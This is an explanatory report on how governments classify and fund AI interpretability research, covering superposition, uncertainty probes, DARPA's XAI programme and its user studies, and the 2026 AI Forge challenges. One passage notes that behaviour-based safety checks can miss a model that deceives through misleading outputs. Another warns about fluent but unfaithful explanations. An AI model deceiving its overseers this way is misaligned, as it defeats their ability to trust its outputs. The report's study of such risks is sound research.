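# How governments classify and fund AI interpretability research

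## What interpretability is and how governments classify research

Interpretability is the study of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces the outputs it does. It began among researchers who wanted to know what neural networks learn, and governments have taken it up over the past decade. The United States funds it largely as a military technology. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government research body, pursues it as safety research. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of certain systems to let the organisations that use them interpret the outputs. All three use similar terms for work that can be quite different.

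### Why a neural network is hard to read

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so anyone with the code can trace a decision back to a line. The developers of a neural network instead choose a structure, training data and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Nobody decides what any given weight should represent. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer can therefore have every weight of a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

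The natural approach is to look at the network's neurons, the small units that each output a number, and ask what makes each one respond. This sometimes works. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2014 visualised the inside of an image-recognition network and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. But in modern language models, most neurons respond to many different concepts. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the idea that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs several into each neuron.

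A network can pack three concepts into two neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across the pair: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the two numbers together identify it. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody can tell what it stands for by watching it alone. If two concepts occur together, their patterns add and become harder to tell apart, which is tolerable as long as it happens rarely. Real models do something similar with thousands of neurons, although the most important or frequent concepts may still get their own neurons.

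### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen loan applications, and the network rejects one.

Transparency means disclosing facts about the system. The bank might publish what the network is for, what data went into it and how often it errs, all without knowing how the network works inside. Explainability means being able to give a person an understandable reason for a particular output, as when the bank writes to tell the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. Interpretability covers all efforts to understand why the system behaves as it does. A researcher might find that the network depends heavily on an applicant's postcode, and work out when it does. Policy documents often treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, though the US standards agency, NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system works and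 "interpretability" for what its output means in context.

The bank's letter may be clear, polite and wrong. If the postcode caused the rejection, an explanation about debts lacks faithfulness: it does not reflect what actually produced the output. Post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after the fact for a model that nobody built to be understandable, are especially exposed to this. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research guide for a US programme on AI for national security, warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and so lead people to trust a system too much. (DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the US military.)

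There are two ways to check the bank's letter. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, for example by submitting the same application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes. A white-box method examines the network's internals. A researcher might find the signal that tracks the postcode and suppress it to see whether the application is still rejected. Mechanistic interpretability is white-box research that tries to identify the components and computations that cause a network's behaviour.

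People disagree about whether black-box work counts as interpretability. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the field as opening the black box and looking inside. DARPA's definition covers making a system's behaviour, decisions and impacts understandable. One of DARPA's research challenges is to find the causes of failures "without access to model internals". The broader definition suits government better, since an agency that buys a commercial model may never see its weights.

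### The instruments of government

A government that wants more interpretability research can publish a strategy, issue a memo on research priorities, fund a programme, back a standard or pass a law. These measures differ in whether they provide funding or impose binding requirements.

America's AI Action Plan is a strategy that the White House published in July 2025. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), technologists often cannot explain a specific output, which makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme under DARPA, but it is not an executive order and does not direct anyone to act (Breaking Defense, *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*). Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025),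 in *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the attention to interpretability but expected the plan to "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines".

A priorities memo is slightly more closely tied to funding. In its memo for fiscal year 2027, the White House (2025) listed interpretability among its areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, but McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the memo "will not directly influence federal spending". *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the memo for fiscal year 2028, gives agencies a new set of priorities "to consider, as appropriate", and no longer lists interpretability. The omission did not cancel any programmes, and DARPA had asked universities about their interest in its programme only the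 month before.

Several bodies must act in turn before a research priority becomes a grant. In the US route described by the Federation of American Scientists, a national research plan lists interpretability as a priority, and the White House budget office instructs agencies to align their budgets with the plan. Agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) then send funding requests to Congress. No public money is committed until Congress appropriates it, after which the agencies make awards.

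Researchers receive that money through funded programmes. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government bodies, run by a nonprofit, that will choose, fund and manage university research. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, individual projects will run for up to a year and receive $750,000 to $3 million or more. Such a programme creates duties only for those who sign its contracts.

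Standards describe good practice or a way of measuring something. Companies can usually ignore them, unless a law or a customer requires compliance. Governments are large customers, and the Federation of American Scientists wants US agencies to prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. It concedes that agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability, which nobody yet knows how to produce.

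Binding regulation, such as the EU AI Act, imposes duties on companies whether or not they have taken public money, and it need not fund any research. Companies pay for compliance themselves and may spend some of that money on interpretability if they find it useful.

### Four questions and five answers

Governments officially classify research into three international categories, listed in *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the US centre for science statistics (NCSES). Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but towards a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The US budget rules relax the definition of basic research slightly. Under these rules, a study of how plant genomes change may count as basic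 research even if it is done with broad applications in mind, while work to optimise the genome of one crop may not.

These categories classify projects by how close they are to use, and much less by what the use is. A probe for battlefield software and a probe for hiring software could both be applied research. Programme documents also do not always keep to the categories. For example, DARPA describes the work it wants from universities as "fundamental" research aimed at solving national security challenges, which combines the language of basic science with a practical aim.

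Classification by purpose needs a different test, and four questions will do:

- What reason do officials give for supporting or requiring the work?
- Which body is responsible for it?
- Which instrument does the government use?
- What counts as success?

Governments classify interpretability in five main ways. As a defence capability, it is meant to let military and intelligence staff use AI with a sound idea of when it will fail. As part of trustworthiness, it is one quality of a good product, along with others such as accuracy and security. As safety research, it is used to find dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing could miss. As a legal duty, it is something a company owes to its customers, to the people its system affects or to a regulator. As basic science, it is valued as knowledge of how neural networks learn and compute, whatever the later use.

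The reasons advocates give for funding research are often misleading on their own, because advocates tend to list every benefit. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, calls interpretability "a subfield of AI safety", presents it as a route to American technological leadership, and asks both a military agency and a science agency to fund it. Who runs the resulting programme and what they measure are better evidence of which purpose prevailed.

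### One tool under five classifications

A probe is a small program that reads a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model turns text into as it processes a question. Probes can be used to estimate when a model is unsure. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe made of a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. Researchers fit the weights on questions for which they know whether the model's answer was right. The probe can make its estimate as soon as the model has processed the question, before it starts writing an answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) traces the approach from simple classifiers of this kind to later ones that combine signals from many layers.

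The obvious black-box alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *U-Space* (2026) notes that such self-reports are often overconfident. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that, for the models and task it studied, stated confidence did little more than separate plausible-looking answers from implausible ones, even when the hidden states clearly showed that the model was calculating from corrupted input.

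It is less certain whether the probe beats simpler methods. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026). *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe on a related problem, predicting when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe scored about 0.76, against 0.668 for a black-box check that queries the model twice. But entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, scored 0.727 without any reading of hidden states. With 135 families of questions, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the probe's lead over entropy could easily be luck.

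How much that result matters depends on who is paying.

A defence agency would justify the probe as a way to warn an analyst who has minutes to decide whether to rely on a model's summary. In its guide, DARPA asks for tools that help personnel "understand model reasoning and uncertainty". DARPA would fund the work through a research contract and would want results on benchmarks that resemble missions, so a good score on physics questions would be at most a first step.

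Treated as a feature of trustworthy products, the same probe helps customers decide how far to rely on an answer. The developer would probably pay for it, while a standards agency worked out how to test it. The natural test is calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers the probe rates as 80% likely to be right should be right. *Confidence Without Cause* also reports the Brier score, which rewards calibration and is better when lower. The probe scored 0.204 and entropy scored 0.214, a small advantage for the probe that a product manager might not think worth the engineering.

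Safety researchers have a stronger reason to study a model's internals. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deception, where the model's outputs may be misleading. A government institute could build the probe with its own staff or fund outsiders to do it, and would judge the probe successful if it caught failures that output tests missed. The institute would also have to account for the caution in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that a probe can read a model's internal state well and still fail to predict what the model will do.

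Work done to meet a legal duty may involve no grant. A company that sells hiring software would pay for the probe itself, to help employers interpret the software's scores. A regulator would care whether employers could understand and use the information. If entropy or a well-written manual achieved that, the company would have little legal reason to examine the model's internals.

For a science agency, the probe's tie with entropy is not a problem, because the probe need not be useful. The grant would fund research into how a model represents its own chances of error, and other researchers would judge whether the finding was new and held up. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a result of this sort, which offers operators a modest gain but gives scientists a real clue about that representation. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little to a simple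 measure of question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, but they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### What depends on the classification

The most immediate consequence is for eligibility. DARPA addressed its notice to US universities and expects to limit key staff on the projects to US citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign laboratory could not lead a project even if it had a better probe. The programme also offers university researchers access to large-scale computing and to leading companies' models, and researchers cannot build a white-box tool without access to a model's internals. The eligibility rules may therefore affect who can do the research as well as who receives funding.

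Classification also affects who sees the results, though less predictably. Even defence research may be shared widely. DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified work, but it also wants participants to share the intellectual property from these projects with the forum's members, preferably under open-source licences that would let anyone use it. A company that builds a probe to satisfy a regulator, by contrast, might not publish its results.

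Funding research is separate from requiring anyone to use the results. An AI company breaks no rule by ignoring every result from AI Forge. But once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a supplier of hiring software in the European Union could be breaking the law if it leaves employers unable to interpret the software's scores, even if no government funded the method that would have helped.

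## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2016–2021

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme paid universities and companies to build machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to users. The agency called for proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Most of the systems classified images and video, answered questions about them, or played video games. The research ended before chatbots, which can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, came into general use. But the researchers tested explanations on thousands of people, and some of their findings about how people use explanations do not depend on the type of model.

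### Why DARPA wanted explanations

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from a large mass of data to investigate further. The software raises false alarms and can get worse as new data drift from its training data, so the analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue. The other is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how to use it on future missions, including some that its designers never planned for.

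DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system where it is reliable and overriding it where it is not, so a good explanation will sometimes make people trust a system less. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), participants used an AI assistant to spot false stories, and some of them saw which words had influenced it. Those participants lost trust in the assistant when they found that it was going by keywords alone, which is a success by DARPA's standard.

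David Gunning, the programme's manager, briefed potential bidders the day after the call came out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed six questions a user would want to ask the system: why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

DARPA thought AI had become hard to explain partly because it had succeeded. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a record of the steps served as an explanation. But those programs were expensive to build and failed in messy real situations. Machine learning worked much better but left no such record.

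### Models, interfaces and psychology

DARPA split the work into three problems: how to make a model more explainable, how to present the explanation, and what makes an explanation work for a person. Each development team had to work on the first two together, because DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on human-computer interaction. By November 2017 the programme had 11 such teams, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists them with their methods.

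The call suggested three ways to make models explainable. "Deep explanation" alters a neural network, or trains a second one alongside it, so that the system can point to features a person would recognise. Gunning gives the example of a bird classifier that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. "Interpretable models" replace the network with something whose structure people can follow, such as the probabilistic logic models that a team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on. "Model induction" leaves the original model unchanged, tests it from outside, and fits a simpler model to its behaviour. The simpler model is an approximation, so it can be wrong about how the original works.

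The interface could use pictures, text or a dialogue in which the user asked for more detail. A Rutgers team's system explained its labels by example. When it labelled a face as angry, it also showed similar and dissimilar faces from the training data.

A separate team at IHMC, a research institute, worked on the psychology of explanation. It was to summarise existing theories and then build a computational model to predict which explanations would be effective. In its account, an explanation changes the user's mental model of how the system works, and a better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. Any of these steps can fail. A user may understand the explanation but learn nothing general from it, or learn how the system works but be unable to use that knowledge under time pressure.

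DARPA chose two kinds of test problem, one for data analysts and one for operators of autonomous systems. For data analysis, a system had to classify items or events in mixed data such as video and text, and help an analyst decide which to pursue. For autonomy, an agent in a simulation had to learn a series of decisions by reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from the rewards that followed. An operator would then review what the agent had done and decide which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomy and three on both.

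### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability. The agency noted in its call that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, so anyone can retrace its path. In his slides, Gunning plotted the usual methods on a chart of accuracy against explainability. The programme aimed to move the whole curve outwards, to make models more explainable at any given level of accuracy. DARPA would then offer future developers a range of designs, so they could choose how much accuracy, if any, to give up.

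The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticised this chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She pointed out that nobody had produced it from data, and that such a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is unusual when the inputs are meaningful quantities. She argued that people who understand a model can often find its mistakes and make it more accurate. She also worried that belief in the trade-off had led many researchers not to try building interpretable models.

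Rudin is right about the chart, which DARPA itself labelled "notional". Beyond the chart, she and DARPA disagree less than it seems. DARPA wrote that the best methods are "often" the least explainable, and Rudin allowed that some applications might need a complete black box. Her argument is strongest for problems like credit scoring, whose inputs are things like income and debt. DARPA's test problems mostly involved pixels and game states, where a short list of rules is much less likely to work.

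Some of the programme's own results also count against a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In a 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, who led the programme with Gunning, reported that researchers at Berkeley had used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture, and corrected its answer when it was not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains were small and the underlying network was no simpler, but explanation did not reduce accuracy in this case.

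### How DARPA planned to measure an explanation

The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The teams were to spend the first 18 months testing their systems on problems they chose themselves, and the remaining 30 months on common problems set by the evaluators. A person would do a task using the system's decisions and explanations, and the evaluators would measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped. They would also test ordinary machine-learning systems with a basic interface as a baseline.

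DARPA called the measurement of explanations "a research challenge in its own right" and proposed five measures:

- User satisfaction: do people rate the explanation as clear and useful?
- Mental model: can they describe the system's strengths and weaknesses, and predict what it will do?
- Task performance: do they make better decisions with the explanation?
- Trust: do they rely on the system when they should?
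- Correctability: can they find and fix its errors? (DARPA marked this one as extra credit.)

These can easily come apart. A pleasant explanation could score well on satisfaction and do nothing for anyone's decisions.

In several later studies, the teams still used games they had built or adapted themselves. This gave them control over the experiments, but it means nobody can rank the methods by comparing scores across studies.

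### A study with 124 participants

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, a DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% of the participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built a simple game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends suffer damage. The agent chooses by estimating the future score for each possible attack. In this case it learned a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The total is the sum of the parts:

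Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and c runs over the six types of reward. Suppose the agent expects an attack on the first quadrant to earn 70 points from enemy forts but lose 20 through damage to friendly forts, and an attack on the second to earn 55 points with no losses. The totals are 50 and 55, so it attacks the second. A bar for each type of reward would show a person that the agent chose the second quadrant because of the risk to friendly forts in the first. These "reward bars" are faithful by construction, since the agent adds up the same numbers to make its choice.

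The other explanation was a set of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that matter most to the model. To make them, the researchers changed one feature of the game at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's estimates moved.

Each group of participants saw the reward bars, the saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

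People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps had a marginal one (p = 0.086). Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a real flaw in the agent, which predicted penalties for attacking its own side even when it was never going to do so.

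The predictions were less encouraging. No group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when it could have saved a friend, every group did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the people with none had the highest. Some of those with both tried to consider everything on the screen, and their group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined.

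For DARPA's purposes, this is a mixed result at best. An operator needs to know what the system will do next, and a better description of the agent did not reliably enable participants to predict this. The game was also much simpler than any mission, although the time limits and the small number of decisions may have limited participants' performance.

### When explanations helped

Across the programme, Turek counted 12,700 participants in user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse,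 as it apparently did at Oregon State. Turek's briefing lists these takeaways without effect sizes, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much explanations help.

Turek also reported that letting users advise a self-driving system raised their trust in it much more than explanations did. The advice reportedly made the car safer too, which matters more, because higher trust is good only if it is warranted.

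*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives a candid account of what went wrong for the team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company. The team trained an agent to play Amidar, an old arcade game. It usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The team wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", which imply that the agent would have carried on if the enemy had not been there, but they could not get sensible ones. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the agent was the problem, so they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, and its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general reason behind them to explain.

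The Oregon State researchers wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the team's agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a type of agent that plans by predicting future states. Each group had 11 people. Those who saw the planning agent's explanations made 48 statements that drew on them to discuss its reasoning, compared with 20 in the other group.

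Users' wrong ideas about the AI were hard to correct even when its failures had an explanation. In Charles River's final study, players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base and could hand half their troops to an AI helper. The researchers had rigged the helper to fail in about a third of the rounds, under specific conditions such as an enemy in the bottom-left quadrant together with an odd number of marines. Some participants gave up on the helper after a few failures. Others understood the explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

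Still, participants understood the helper better and scored higher after seeing the explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the quadrant where the helper failed. The rigging made this a fair test of whether people can use a correct explanation, but it also guaranteed that a short, correct explanation existed. Such an explanation does not always exist, as the Amidar agent shows.

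Training people to use explanations may matter as much as improving the explanations. Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. All participants used the same explanations to look for flaws in an agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the rest. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

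### Persuasive or faithful?

All five of DARPA's measures assess the user, and none directly compares the explanation with what the model computed, so an explanation could in principle score well by being convincing. Herman (2017) raises this concern in general terms, without discussing DARPA, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman argues that people understand and trust explanations more readily when these match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, tests on people can favour explanations that share the error, and researchers spread the bias when they copy the highest-scoring methods. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) classes mental-model, performance, satisfaction and trust measures all as tests of persuasiveness.

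This seems right about satisfaction. The StarCraft players who rejected a correct explanation because no human would fail that way would presumably have rated it poorly, and they might have preferred a false explanation that sounded more human.

The objection is less convincing for prediction and performance, which DARPA's plan also measured. A player who believed a false explanation of the helper would use the helper in the wrong rounds and lose points. These measures therefore made it harder for an explanation to succeed just by being appealing.

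But it is only a partial answer. The bank's letter attributes the rejection to the applicant's debts, when the network actually used her postcode. If people in the disfavoured postcodes also tend to have large debts, anyone who believes the letter will predict most rejections correctly. Evaluators would catch the error only if they included enough applicants with low debts and a disfavoured postcode, and they would already need some idea of what the network was doing to know to include them. DARPA did not always discourage plausible stories either. Its call suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" a black-box model's reasoning.

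The danger is greater with systems that write well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and a neuroradiology study in which detailed rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong. These results are hard to reconcile with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, unless the kind of explanation matters a great deal. Users can spot an error when an explanation shows that a classifier relied on the wrong part of an image, but a fluent paragraph can hide the error. The paper proposes making users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong, much as the after-action review did.

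### A military programme with a civilian measure of success

XAI looks like a defence programme on three of the four questions for classifying research. Its stated reason was that the Department of Defense needed people to be able to manage increasingly autonomous systems. DARPA was responsible for the programme, and a naval laboratory served as evaluator. DARPA funded the work through research contracts and similar agreements, and ruled out grants.

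The programme's measures of success were understanding, appropriate trust and better decisions, which a hospital or a bank would also want from an AI product. Gunning's 2017 update listed medicine, finance, law and transport alongside the military as fields that needed explainable AI, and Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on explanations for radiologists. Students and online volunteers could serve as test subjects because the programme mostly measured general human abilities.

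XAI therefore belongs under both defence capability and trustworthiness. Its military purpose determined the source of funding and shaped the test problems, but had much less influence on what counted as a good explanation. This made the results easy to reuse outside defence, but left open whether an explanation that helps a student with a game would also help an analyst make a real decision with far more at stake.

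### What happened to the toolkit

DARPA required the teams to deliver software and encouraged them to make it open source. The results went into the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, a public collection of the programme's tools and research. Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley team, built the first version in a one-year follow-on to the programme.

The toolkit then moved to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which was assembling tools for testing AI systems across the department. The work there has concentrated on computer vision, including image classification and object detection, as Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a second contract, worth $2.2 million, to continue developing XAITK and a companion toolkit that tests robustness.

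One of the toolkit's main packages produces saliency maps, which *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) describes as a common way to show which input features an algorithm attended to. Saliency maps had helped less than reward bars at Oregon State, but an image classifier has no rewards to break down. A tester can still use a map to check whether the classifier is responding to the aircraft or the runway. The people who now use the toolkit to test AI for the Pentagon are more like the test operator in DARPA's original call than the analyst.

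## Interpretability as a national security capability

In July 2025, four years after the XAI research ended, the White House asked DARPA in America's AI Action Plan to lead another interpretability programme. By then the systems that concerned officials were large language models, which private companies had built but did not fully understand. DARPA responded with AI Forge, which it launched with two civilian agencies in June 2026.

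### The Action Plan's argument

In the plan, the White House argues for interpretability on the grounds that models nobody can explain are hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence. It also says, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that breakthroughs would let the United States use AI to its "fullest potential" in national security.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model is unpredictable because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. A government could likewise test a model thousands of times and rely on the average results. But those averages are a good guide only if the model is used in conditions similar to the tests. In a war it may not be, since the terrain and equipment change and an enemy looks for situations that the testers missed.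 Knowing what the model responds to could help an operator judge how it will behave in those situations. The argument is therefore stronger for defence than for many civilian uses, where conditions change more slowly.

The White House also had the start of a civilian argument for interpretability but did not pursue it. Elsewhere in the plan, it attributes the slow adoption of AI in sectors such as health care partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology". But the remedies it recommends there are national standards, measurements of productivity, and places to try out AI under regulators' supervision. It mentions interpretability only in connection with high-stakes uses, and the benefit it promises is to national security.

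The plan recommends three actions on interpretability:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Its partners are NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.
- A new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan should give priority to fundamental advances in the same three fields. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is responsible for that plan.
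- The departments of defence, energy and homeland security, along with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, should coordinate a hackathon. Academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws. No agency has the lead.

Interpretability was a popular request among the more than 10,000 people and organisations that sent the government ideas for the AI Action Plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted federal research on interpretability among the recommendations that "made the cut". On the day of the plan's release, President Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, but they dealt with data centre permits, exports of American AI and ideological bias in models, not interpretability. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities, which the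 Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists as energy dominance, technology exports and removing barriers to innovation.

OSTP still does not appear to have published the promised strategic plan, so agencies outside AI Forge lack the longer-term guidance on interpretability that the White House said it would give them. The government collected comments on the plan from April 29 to May 29, 2025, before the Action Plan came out. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, includes these comments and describes a future plan covering the next three to five years.

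### Who runs AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge in close collaboration with CAISI, and all three guided the choice of research problems. NSF is best known for curiosity-driven science, but it takes part through its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which NSF says aims to speed up critical technologies and make the United States more competitive.

Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, explained the programme's structure in DARPA's launch announcement. The leading AI companies have the largest models and the computing power to run them, while universities do deep research and train the next generation of researchers. Some problems need both, and Marge thinks neither side can easily tackle them alone. AI Forge is meant to bring the two together to work on problems that military and intelligence agencies have.

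Those problems come from a list agreed at a workshop in January 2026 by eight frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. In June 2026 it published the resulting fifteen challenges in a research guide, *AI Forge*. Five concern interpretability, and the others fall under "AI Control: Ensuring Reliable Performance" and "Adversarial Robustness: Building Secure AI for Contested Environments". DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, so the first revision is due around December 2026.

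The guide opens with what DARPA calls a "strategic gap" between commercial AI and military needs. A military system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. Companies see little immediate profit in solving these problems, so DARPA considers this work underfunded.

### What "operational interpretability" adds

DARPA wants the field to "move beyond explanations in routine settings toward operational interpretability". It wants methods that suit particular users, work on large systems and can be verified, and it wants researchers to measure them on benchmarks that resemble missions.

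Suppose an AI agent plans supply convoys, and an officer wants to know why it chose the northern road. A routine explanation might be that road conditions mattered most, which is true but of little use to her. An operational explanation would be that the agent is relying on a map feed that stopped updating this morning, and that it will keep choosing the northern road until the feed returns. She could then override the agent for the day. She would also need evidence that the explanation was correct, because acting on a false one could be worse than having none.

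DARPA's earlier XAI program aimed at explanations that help people make decisions, but its measures did not directly test the explanations themselves. With AI Forge, DARPA also wants evidence about the explanations. It asks for causal claims that researchers can test against the model's behaviour, and for continuous checks on explanations once a system is in use.

AI Forge still lacks a way to tell whether a method has succeeded. DARPA asks for rigorous benchmarks but does not specify how well an officer should be able to predict an agent's behavior, or how often an explanation may be wrong. Operational interpretability is a goal for researchers, but a procurement official could not yet write it into a contract as a requirement.

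### The five interpretability challenges

Many current interpretability methods find only correlations. A researcher studying the convoy planner might find an internal signal that rises whenever the planner avoids a certain bridge. The signal may cause the planner to avoid the bridge, or a report of heavy rain may cause both. The researcher could find out which by suppressing the signal and checking whether the planner still avoids the bridge. The same test would work for the bank's postcode signal.

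Academics have begun to do causal tests of this kind, and DARPA wants the tests to work on deployed systems. Researchers would have to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms behave under stress and how they change while the system is running. The last two are probably the hardest, because a model given unusual inputs may not use the mechanism that researchers confirmed in the laboratory. DARPA also thinks researchers could apply the same tools to models trained on scientific data, to look for concepts that people have not thought of yet.

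**Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures.** Suppose the planner sends a convoy to an abandoned depot on day 20 because it misread a message on day 2. Today's black-box tests typically measure how changing an input affects the system's next action, so they would miss the connection. An investigator would need a record of everything the planner saw and did so that she could rerun the sequence with the message corrected and see whether the convoy still went to the wrong place. One rerun would not be enough, because the planner may behave slightly differently each time and small differences can grow over eighteen days.

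DARPA wants tools that continuously monitor a model's behaviour, detect failures that matter for policy and keep verifiable records, so that operators can work out who or what was responsible. The tools would have to work without access to the model's internals, which an agency renting a commercial model does not have.

Experts now have to analyse each model largely by hand, which becomes impractical when there are many models and their uses keep changing. DARPA wants systems that automatically produce explanations from text, images, audio and other sensor data, and that adapt them to the reader, because the officer and the official who certifies the planner need to know different things about it.

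DARPA requires continuous verification because automated explanations can be fluent but false. An AI system could do some of the checking, but it could also make mistakes. The causal methods from the first challenge offer a more independent test. If an automated explanation attributes a decision to the rain report, removing the report should change the decision.

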